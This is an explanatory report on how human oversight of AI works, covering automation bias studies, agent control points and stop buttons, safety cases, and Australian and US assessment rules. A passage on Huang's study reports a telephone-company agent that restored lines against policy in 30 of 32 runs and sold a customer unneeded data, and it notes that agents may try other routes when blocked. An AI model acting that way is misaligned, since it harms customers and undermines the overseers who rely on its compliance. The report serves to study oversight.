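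In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit as well as the harm. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with nearly five helpful changes for every harmful one. The 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong are the important ones for oversight. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%).

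Some studies report much lower rates of harm, but they divide by all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful error from it in 12. That is 0.2% of all observations, but about 10% of those where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and made only 29 changes for the better. Time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

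*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the worst results, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI product had produced the suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

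These results vary too much for the hospital to use a figure from any of them. It has to plant harmful answers among the ones its own nurses review and count how many the nurses stop. To show with 95% confidence that the nurses catch at least nine in ten, it needs them to catch 29 planted answers without a miss (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). The answers should cover different kinds of error and go to many nurses, since the hospital could learn little about the others from a single very careful nurse.

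### Explanations, warnings and training

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing the AI's reasons helps reviewers spot its mistakes. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and some of the difference may come from harder questions, but a source that seems relevant can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

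The form of the explanation seems to matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. One plausible reason is that a reader can look for a faulty step in a chain of reasoning but not in a list.

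Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

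The traffic light is itself an AI checker, so it will stay green if the three models make the same mistake. The researchers planted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than the errors language models make on their own. The hospital would have to test the light on real errors.

Training alone looks insufficient. All 44 doctors in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed advice still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

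### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them, which restrict decisions made solely by machines, stress officials' discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. Officials often follow wrong advice, and Green says this automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. When officials override an algorithm, they tend to make the decision worse. American judges, for example, frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial.

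His more original claim is that the promise of oversight lets governments adopt systems they should have rejected, and then shifts the blame to junior staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

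Green finds a related confusion in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consult a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It approved the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and then somebody has to show that it improves them.

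The newer medical studies support only part of the first claim. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did better with AI than without it, and usually resisted its errors. Green is also writing about people who judge an algorithm's individual predictions. Seeing a person in front of a shuttle and pressing a button is easier, if there is time.

His point about legitimacy is harder to answer, and it applies to Malaysia. An agency could satisfy MOSTI's definition of human-in-the-loop by assigning a clerk to oversee a poor system, because the definition requires the capability to intervene but doesn't require evidence that clerks use it well. The EU's Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". An assessor could read that as requiring evidence, but the article specifies no test.

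Green proposes that agencies test an algorithm and its users together before adopting it, rather than remove people and let the algorithm run alone. Agencies would test first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, publish the results, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring afterwards. Joint testing would also catch cases where the person adds little. *AI Consilium* describes recent trials in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

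Review processes can also be designed to make disagreement easier. A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's cannot copy it, and Green cites experiments in which this helped. It does not fully solve the problem, since the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers. It also leaves a record of how often reviewers would have been right on their own. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes it easier to agree with the system. Requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements as well would reduce that pressure.

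The simplest safeguard is to assume that oversight catches no errors until there is evidence that it does. Until the nurses have caught enough planted errors, the hospital should calculate its risk as though they caught none, and the rest of the system should meet the risk limit without them. Australia's guidance for government agencies, *Reliability and safety*, similarly suggests studying users' behaviour to confirm that safeguards against overreliance work. But Green points out that even perfect oversight would not justify a system whose purpose violates people's rights.

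### When a system takes thousands of actions

A clerk can check the hospital's bookings as long as the agent handles only about one request a minute. Suppose the hospital extends the agent to all its clinics and it takes 10,000 actions a day. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take almost 28 hours, or about three and a half shifts. If ten of the actions were harmful, a clerk would approve about 1,000 before reaching one, and would probably have stopped reading carefully by then. Checking a random 1% would take only 17 minutes and would help estimate the error rate over time, but it would have only about a 10% chance of including any of that day's harmful actions.

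People therefore have to intervene in fewer places. TS 8200 uses the term "control points" for the parts of a system where someone can apply control. An agent's permissions are the earliest of these, and they work even when nobody is watching. If the calendar blocks the agent from moving an appointment by more than 14 days, no clerk has to notice the attempt. Setting such limits is a form of what MOSTI calls human-in-command.

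Clerks can then concentrate on steps that nobody can undo, such as telling a patient to stop taking a medicine before an operation. If there are 50 of these a day, one clerk can spend five minutes on each in just over four hours. The hospital still has to decide which steps count as irreversible, and steps that are easy to undo one at a time can be hard to undo in large numbers. A clerk can easily return one appointment to its original time, but not 3,000 after the patients have rearranged their week.

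The remaining control point is the stop button. An agent that moves an appointment may cancel the old one before it books the new one, and stopping it between those steps would leave the patient with no appointment. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the hospital's engineers make each move an atomic operation, a stop can take effect only before or after it, which comes closer to the halt "in a safe state" that Article 14 requires.

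The button should also work if the agent does not respond to a command to stop. TS 8200 describes an "out of control state", in which a system cannot listen for or execute instructions. The hospital can prepare for this by having the button withdraw the agent's access to the calendar. Testers should press the button at the busiest hour and count the actions that still go through, including those of any other agents that the agent has started. The hospital also needs enough clerks to keep urgent bookings going while the agent is stopped, or its managers will be reluctant to let anyone press the button.

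A limit on speed gives people time to use the button. Suppose staff need ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. If it can cancel ten appointments a second, 6,000 patients will have lost theirs by then. If the calendar accepts only one cancellation every two minutes, about five will.

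## Joining the evidence into an assurance case

The shuttle company can collect trial records for its perception component, results from staged tests of its emergency brake and measurements of how fast its remote operators respond. None of these alone shows that the shuttle is safe enough to run. An assurance case is the written argument that connects this evidence to that conclusion. Engineers call it a safety case when the conclusion is about safety.

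*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Under this approach, a regulator sets goals instead of detailed rules, and the operator has to show how it meets those goals. This suits technology that changes faster than rules do, but it also lets a company choose the argument that others will judge it on.

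### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The brake misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people the cameras miss". The context specifies where the claim applies and what its words mean. Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a trial log. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof.

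It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case for an advanced AI model that attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If a model fails to carry out an attack in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. The safety case needs an argument that the second explanation is wrong.

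### A small case for the shuttle

The top claim is that the shuttle is safe enough to carry staff between the factory's two gates, where "safe enough" means at most one dangerous missed stop per million operating hours. The context is the operating conditions, including the marked route, the top speed, the weather and about 20 people crossing each hour. Four branches support the claim.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
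|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The network misses no more than one person in 20,000 | 60,000 encounters without a miss | The trial had the same mix of people, light and weather as normal service |
| Emergency brake | The brake misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people whom the network misses | 3,000 staged network failures without a miss by the brake | The staged failures resemble real ones |
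| Remote operator | The operator can halt the shuttle in time in 999 of 1,000 emergencies | Unannounced trials with the usual operators | Emergencies in service are no harder to notice than those in the trials |
| Monitoring in use | The company will notice if conditions or miss rates change, and will then stop the shuttle | Counts of people crossing; drills with planted faults | Managers will accept the delay |

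Multiplying the two miss rates together and applying the result to 20 people an hour gives exactly the limit in the top claim. This figure excludes the operator because the shuttle raises no alarm when it misses someone. The operator's branch of the argument covers other emergencies, such as smoke in the cabin. Monitoring helps the company notice when the other claims go out of date, though it does not make the shuttle safer on its first day.

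The case has a gap because the perception and brake branches use up the whole limit, leaving nothing for other causes, such as worn brake pads and software crashes. The engineers have to tighten the perception limit and add branches for those causes.

The branches may also be inconsistent with each other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components verified separately can form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions conflict. Suppose the perception team counts a person as found if the network detects them at least five metres ahead. The shuttle needs about eight metres to stop, so it could hit someone the trial log records as found.

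The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the staged failures resemble real ones. The company can count encounters and measure stopping distances, but it has only its engineers' judgement that dummies in dark clothing and artificial rain represent the conditions that will make the cameras fail in service. The brake and the cameras may also both fail in fog, and this doubt would defeat the top claim even if the perception claim were true.

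### Searching for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a "defeater". Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires the people writing a case to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not justify the claim, for example that none of the staged trials took place in fog. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, service records might show that the brake missed three of 60 people whom the cameras had also missed. A brake that just met its limit would do that badly only about once in 30,000 times.

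The method also asks whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. If e is the evidence, c the claim and ¬c its negation, one measure of the evidence's weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)].

The resulting weight is close to 1 if the evidence is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and 0 if it is equally likely either way. Suppose a good brake has a 70% chance of getting through all 3,000 staged failures. A brake that fails only in fog would have the same 70% chance if no trial took place in fog, so the trials would have zero weight against the doubt that the brake fails in fog. If half the trials took place in fog, and the brake missed one person in ten there, it would have practically no chance of passing, and the weight would be almost 1. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough ratings such as "low" and "high" instead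 of numbers. This is sensible, since few teams could justify a figure like 70%.

They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. The shuttle's argument becomes deductive if the engineers add the claim that only missed detections cause dangerous missed stops. This claim is false, as the brake pads show, but once it is written down, somebody has to look for evidence and will find that it is false. Where a deductive step seems impossible, the people making the argument have to acknowledge the gap.

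Under Assurance 2.0, a case is good enough when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. The company could answer the doubt about fog by fitting a fog sensor and keeping the shuttle parked on foggy mornings, and record smaller doubts as examined and accepted. The standard is demanding because it also covers doubts that nobody has thought of.

### Notation, scope and process

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw a case as a diagram. It calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions", and connects them in a tree with the context alongside. Three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN, according to a 2014 source cited by Feakins and colleagues. A diagram makes it easy to spot a goal with nothing underneath it, but not to judge whether a strategy is sound. For example, a diagram of the shuttle's case would have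 looked tidy even without the brake pads. Engineers can use GSN with the reasoning rules of Assurance 2.0, which has a similar notation of its own.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from the University of York, uses GSN but widens what the case has to cover. Its top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Safety arguments for each system, and then for each AI model in it, sit below. For a model built for one purpose, such as the shuttle's perception network, engineers can use AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine-learned components. A general-purpose model needs an argument for each of its dangerous capabilities, showing either that the capability cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The hospital's booking agent would need both kinds of argument,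 one for its use in booking and one for the underlying language model.

The ethical argument also covers how the shuttle's risks and benefits are shared, which the limit on missed stops does not. Staff who ride the shuttle save time, but contractors who only walk across its route bear a risk and get no benefit. Under the BIG argument, the company must eliminate unacceptable combinations of risk and benefit, perhaps by letting contractors ride too. But this wider scope makes the case harder to complete. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They also wrote in 2025 that safety arguments for the most advanced general-purpose models were at an early stage and had not yet been independently scrutinized.

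Kapusta and colleagues' framework for US defence systems mainly sets out when to do the work and who has to accept it. In the "prepare" phase, developers document the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse. They also define the claims, what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept it. In the "establish" phase, they test the system, fix what they find and test again, until the relevant stakeholders accept the case. The "maintain" phase lasts as long as the system is in use. Developers monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

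The framework brings together reviews that separate military offices usually carry out. A security team might check the shuttle's software for known vulnerabilities while a safety team checks its brakes, without either team checking whether a printed pattern on a jacket could hide the wearer from the cameras. But the framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, choose methods or assign roles. Two programmes could both follow it even if one's risk limit were a hundred times the other's. Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before anyone can use it in practice.

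### Recent cases for AI systems

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how developers currently build safety cases for AI. They sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, then produced templates, which can save teams from starting from scratch, and four patterns for recurring problems. One pattern covers systems for which there is no agreed right answer to test against. Developers often argue that such a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. But Lee and colleagues point out that those people or software may never have been certified, so the comparison doesn't show that the new system is good enough.

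Another pattern covers model updates, which the owner may not control, as in the hospital's case. Lee and colleagues also applied their approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. A single application can show how to use the templates, but not that they lead to safer systems.

Yu and colleagues built an assurance case for SimLingo, the driving system that combines camera images with written instructions. They listed nine driving situations, worked out what could go wrong in each, and rated those hazards by how severe, likely and controllable they were. The results helped them break down their two claims, about rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. The top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the context restricts this to a simulator, with one camera and pedestrians who move at random. Someone who read only the goal could mistake it for a claim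 about a car on a road.

The published case treats each instruction as either safe or dangerous in a given situation, and leaves ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. "Go round him" could be safe or dangerous, depending on who "him" refers to and what is coming the other way. The case therefore does not support the claim that SimLingo safely handles the passenger instructions most likely to cause trouble.

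Developers of language-model agents often have several kinds of evidence but no way to combine them. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposed a ledger that lists each requirement and records whether the evidence establishes it, addresses it without establishing it, or does not address it. Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs in which an agent using an early-2025 Claude model helped simulated customers of a telephone company.

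| Check, added in this order | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score, based on the outcome | 231 |
| Rules taken from the company's policy | 391 |
| Whether the agent's own information supported its actions | 401 |
| A monitor trained to predict failure | 407 |

Each check found problems that the earlier ones had missed. The policy forbids the agent from restoring a phone line once it has seen that the line's contract has ended. That situation arose in 32 runs and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them, yet the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2, which broke none of the listed rules. The monitor, however, mostly matched the benchmark's verdicts because it was trained on them, so its agreement with the benchmark is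 not independent confirmation.

Much remained unsupported. The 49 unflagged runs may contain failures that none of the checks covers. The agent kept seven of the 20 rules throughout, but this shows only that it kept them in these runs. The runs came from 114 tasks, each repeated four times, so even a rule that applied in every run and was never broken could have a violation rate of up to 2.6% at 95% confidence. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give a misleadingly low 0.66%. The ledger has no estimate of the probability that the agent breaks at least one rule in real service, the number a telephone company would most want.

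Huang also tested a gate, a simple program that refuses forbidden actions. When Huang replayed the recordings through it, the gate blocked all 30 forbidden restorations. It can guarantee that a gated agent follows this rule, provided every restoration request passes through it. Huang did not let the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence about whether the gated agent would follow the other 19 rules. The hospital should be equally careful after adding a check to its calendar, because an agent may try something else when refused.

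### Why critics distrust safety cases

People who must argue that a shuttle is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. This reply addresses the concern that safety cases divert effort from collecting evidence better than it addresses the concern about bias.

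Bloomfield and Rushby address bias more directly by having a different team write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. This team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but it may attack unimportant points if it works in complete isolation. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) could give the team a starting list of defeaters from published cases, though nobody had tested the list with users when the paper came out.

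Publishing the case also helps readers find errors. Borg and colleagues checked one result for SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake, against a looser limit than the written one, which is the kind of error that critics predict. A reader could find the mismatch because the published case included the requirement, the test and the conclusion.

Another objection is to calculating how confident people should be in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and, by varying the proposers' own examples, got implausible results from every one. Even simply multiplying the confidence in each claim can mislead. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the shuttle's four branches, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 81% sure of all four. With 20 claims, the figure falls to 36%. A thorough case that covers brake pads and software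 crashes can therefore score lower than a careless one that omits them, for the same shuttle.

Assurance 2.0 avoids some of this by judging whether the argument is sound separately from how confident people are in it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses the method, argues that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that it left practitioners to set the thresholds for how much confidence is enough. The shuttle company would do better to give numbers for things it can count, such as missed pedestrians, and to describe the remaining doubts in words.

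The most serious objection is that a persuasive document can replace the work it is supposed to describe. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

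The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence about ordinary flights, but they treated it as a reason not to look hard for hazards, and the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts the inquiry's conclusion that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

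Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a good one begins with the design. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They criticise many safety cases for advanced AI models for concentrating on tests just before release. The defenders are right about what a good case involves, but the Nimrod team had time, money and an independent adviser, and still produced a worthless one. A practical warning sign is a case that has never led anyone to change the system. For example, a reviewer should question the purpose of the shuttle company's case if the company wrote hundreds of pages but never fitted a fog sensor, moved a camera or lowered a speed limit.

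There is little evidence on whether assurance cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge criticism that robust evidence is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The effect is hard to isolate. British industries adopted safety cases after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988, and disasters tend to prompt many other changes at the same time.

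Individual examples show that the approach can change a design. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can harm these patients. In 2,160 comparisons of one dose with the next, the model recommended such a change 35% of the time, while doctors had made one 3% of the time. Guided by AMLAS, the developers penalised large changes during training, and the model's rate fell to 8%. But there was no comparison team working without a safety case, and such a team might have found the same problem.

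Researchers could test whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws. They could plant flaws in the evidence for several systems, give half the reviewers a structured case and the other half the same evidence without one, and count how many flaws each group finds. This would not show whether writing a case leads engineers to build a safer system.

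## Self-assessment before deployment

An assurance case can take years to write, as the Nimrod's did. A government agency that wants to use an AI tool is more likely to fill in a form about its own project and have one of its own officials approve it. Australia has made such a form compulsory for much of its federal government. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) announced the policy that requires the form in December 2025, and it took effect on 15 December.

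### Which Australian uses need an assessment

The duty applies to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", according to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. These are mainly departments and other bodies that are legally part of the government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists five criteria, and a use that meets any one of them needs an assessment:

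- Its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment.
- The public may deal with it directly, or feel its effects significantly, without human review.
- Its designers intend it to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

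These criteria would cover most tools that read letters from citizens, but usually not grammar checkers or search engines with AI features. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires an agency to finish the assessment, and carry out any risk treatments it has agreed to, before it deploys the tool. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. In early 2026 the Department of Social Services listed most of the policy's requirements as "In development", according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page.

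Two people must sign each assessment. An assessing officer, who may come from the team that wants the tool, fills in the form, and an approving officer accepts it, including its risk ratings. Each use also has an accountable owner. The Digital Transformation Agency allows the owner to serve as one of the two officers, so the person responsible for a project can approve its assessment.

The first four of the form's twelve sections screen projects by risk. The assessing officer rates eight kinds of risk, such as unfair discrimination and harm to individuals, by likelihood and consequence, and the highest rating becomes the overall rating. If every risk is low, the approving officer can end the assessment there. The questions about reliability and safety are in section 6, so an agency doesn't have to answer them for a project with a low rating. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must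 complete the form, redesign the project until the risks are low, or drop it.

If a project is rated high-risk, a board or senior executive has to govern it and review it at least once a year. The agency must also report the project to the DTA once it has decided to go ahead, but it doesn't need the DTA's permission.

### A triage tool goes through the questions

Suppose a benefits agency receives 2,000 claims a week. A language model reads each claim and marks it as urgent if the person cannot buy food or is about to lose their home. About one claim in 20 is truly urgent. Staff handle marked claims the same day and the rest within six weeks. Staff decide every claim, but someone whose urgent claim the model misses could wait six weeks without money.

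The tool is clearly in scope, but its rating is less clear. In the DTA's guidance, "moderate" harm means noticeable negative effects on the public, and "major" harm means distress and potentially lasting damage. One officer could rate six weeks without money as moderate and another could rate it as major. Under the guidance, officers who disagree should choose the higher rating, but this helps only if a second officer is consulted.

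If the rating is medium or high, the agency has to answer the questions on reliability and safety. For seven of these questions, the table gives two possible answers. Either would fill the box, but only the second contains something an approving officer can check.

| Question | Statement of intent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data suitable? | "We will use recent and representative claims" | Counts of past claims by type, language and region, and how often two officers agreed on which were urgent |
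| Is the purchased model suitable? | "The supplier is reputable" | The supplier's test results, the version they apply to, and a contract that fixes that version |
| What did testing find? | "We will test the tool thoroughly" | Misses and false alarms on past claims, compared with limits set beforehand |
| What did a pilot find? | "A pilot will identify any problems" | The number of urgent claims in the pilot and how many the tool missed |
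| How will you monitor it? | "We will review performance regularly" | Results from a trial run of the checks, and the name of the person who acts on them |
| Can you disengage it? | "Staff can switch it off at any time" | The record of a drill in which staff sorted a day's claims without it |
| Do operators have the training they need? | "All staff will complete a course" | The share of planted errors that trained staff caught |

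The agency could get its testing evidence from its own archive of past claims. Suppose it requires that the tool miss no more than one urgent claim in 50. To show this at 95% confidence, the agency would have to test the tool on 149 urgent claims without a miss. Because about 5% of claims are urgent, it would need about 3,000 past claims. Officers would first have to read these and agree on which were urgent. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because a tool that marked every claim as routine would be 95% accurate.

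The DTA's guidance on testing is lenient. It suggests that agencies "consider" acceptance criteria, and it allows the officer to outline a plan if testing has not happened yet. That makes sense at the design stage, when the assessment has to begin. But the agency could finalise the form with a plan instead of test results, unless the approving officer insists on results.

The remaining question in this part of the form is about Indigenous data. Agencies must follow a separate government framework for information that is about Indigenous people or may affect them, and the guidance suggests checking whether a data set can be separated by Indigenous status. For the triage tool, separating the data this way would show whether the tool misses urgent claims from First Nations people more often than others. But if First Nations people make 4% of the urgent claims, only about six of the 149 test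 cases would be theirs. Even if the tool missed none of the six, the agency could rule out only miss rates above about 39%, so it would have to deliberately look for more urgent claims from First Nations people.

A pilot can also look more reassuring than it is. If the agency tries the tool for four weeks on 200 claims a week, about 40 of the 800 will be urgent. Even if the tool finds them all, the result is only good evidence that it misses no more than about one urgent claim in 14. Staff also have to read all 800 claims to find any urgent ones the tool marked as routine. The 2024 draft of *Reliability and safety* asked whether an agency had conducted, "or will" conduct, a pilot, so "yes" could mean that the pilot was finished or only planned. The current guidance is better because it has separate instructions for agencies that have finished a pilot, are planning one or have decided against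 it.

Before deployment, the agency can only describe how it plans to monitor the tool, but it can work out whether that plan would detect a problem. At the permitted miss rate, about two urgent claims a week would end up among some 1,900 routine ones. Staff who checked 100 random claims from that group each week would find a missed urgent claim about once every ten weeks. If the tool missed five times as many, they would still find only about one every two weeks. The agency therefore needs another source of warnings, such as a phone line for people in desperate situations.

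The answer to the question about disengaging the tool depends on staffing. Without the tool, officers would have to sort 2,000 claims a week by hand. At three minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. If the agency has moved the officers who used to do this work elsewhere, unsorted claims would pile up once the tool was switched off.

### What the Australian pilot found

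From September to November 2024, 21 agencies volunteered to try a draft of the form. They reported 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the initial filter because the risks were low and 14 went further. The agencies did not specify whether the other seven went past the filter. Only two uses had a high risk rating.

No agency completed any of the 14 longer assessments during the pilot, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. None of the assessments got through the legal review, and only a handful went to a formal governance body. The pilot lasted three months and the form was voluntary, so agencies might still finish a compulsory one. But the DTA made the form compulsory without having seen anyone complete the part intended for riskier projects.

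In 15 of the 23 surveys that agencies returned, staff reported that the form had helped them identify risks their existing processes would have missed. About 41% reported that it led to changes in the project. These figures are encouraging for a form that nearly 90% of respondents finished within five working days. However, the volunteers were judging their own assessments, and the 41% does not separate small changes, such as a new privacy notice, from large ones, such as a redesigned model. The DTA was studying how easy the form was to use, so the pilot is not evidence that the answers were correct.

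Rating the risks caused the most trouble, with 43% of survey responses in the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) report *Findings and recommendations* mentioning it as particularly challenging. Participants said that officers "don't know what they don't know" about the ways AI can cause harm. The DTA suggests that some projects may have avoided the longer assessment because staff underestimated the risks involved.

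Under the draft, officers also had to take planned safeguards into account when rating the risks. A team could therefore get a low rating by promising to add safeguards, and then skip the questions about whether those safeguards worked. In the final version, officers first rate the risk with only standard controls in place, and rate it again after describing the additional safeguards. This is probably the most valuable change from the pilot.

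### The American rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, set comparable rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven practices for such uses:

- test the AI before deployment
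- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the operators
- provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer human review and appeals where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

The two countries' rules differ most in who checks the assessment and what happens if an agency does not comply.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
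| What triggers the full requirements | An in-scope use with any medium or high risk | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action |
| Who checks | An approving officer, who may own the project | A reviewer in the agency who took no part in development |
| Testing | Results, or a plan if there are none yet | Required before deployment |
| Ways around the requirements | A low rating | A finding that the use is not high-impact, a waiver or a pilot |
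| Where the use is listed | The agency's internal register | A public inventory |

The American reviewer is an improvement, but can only comment. An official who has seen the comments then signs to accept the risk. An agency must stop using AI that does not follow the practices. If a supplier won't reveal its code or data, a common excuse for not testing, the memorandum requires the agency to test from outside, for instance by sending the model queries and observing the answers. The benefits agency could do this with its 3,000 old claims. The memorandum also lets it give test data to the supplier and receive the results, but it would then have to trust the supplier not to train on the data. Like Australia, the United States leaves each agency to decide what test result is good enough.

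The phrase "principal basis" matters most for a case like the triage tool. OMB presumes that AI used to judge claims for critical benefits is high-impact, but an agency can overturn the presumption with a written explanation to its chief AI officer. The benefits agency could argue that its staff decide every claim and the tool only sorts the queue. That argument would be weak, because the tool alone determines who waits six weeks and OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. However, the official who has to accept or reject the argument works for the same agency.

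A chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible". The four-week trial of the triage tool would probably be exempt, although its 800 claimants would need the money as much as anyone else.

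### What American agencies have reported

Public inventories show how completely agencies fill in their forms. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined more than 3,600 uses that 41 agencies reported for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risks.

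Agencies were due to publish these inventories in January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the seven practices in place, so some of the blanks behind that figure may reflect unfinished work. Others may reflect work that nobody wrote down. Completed fields are also limited evidence, since an agency can report that it tested a tool without publishing the result. FedScoop reported that the Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository", where outsiders cannot compare the answers with the evidence.

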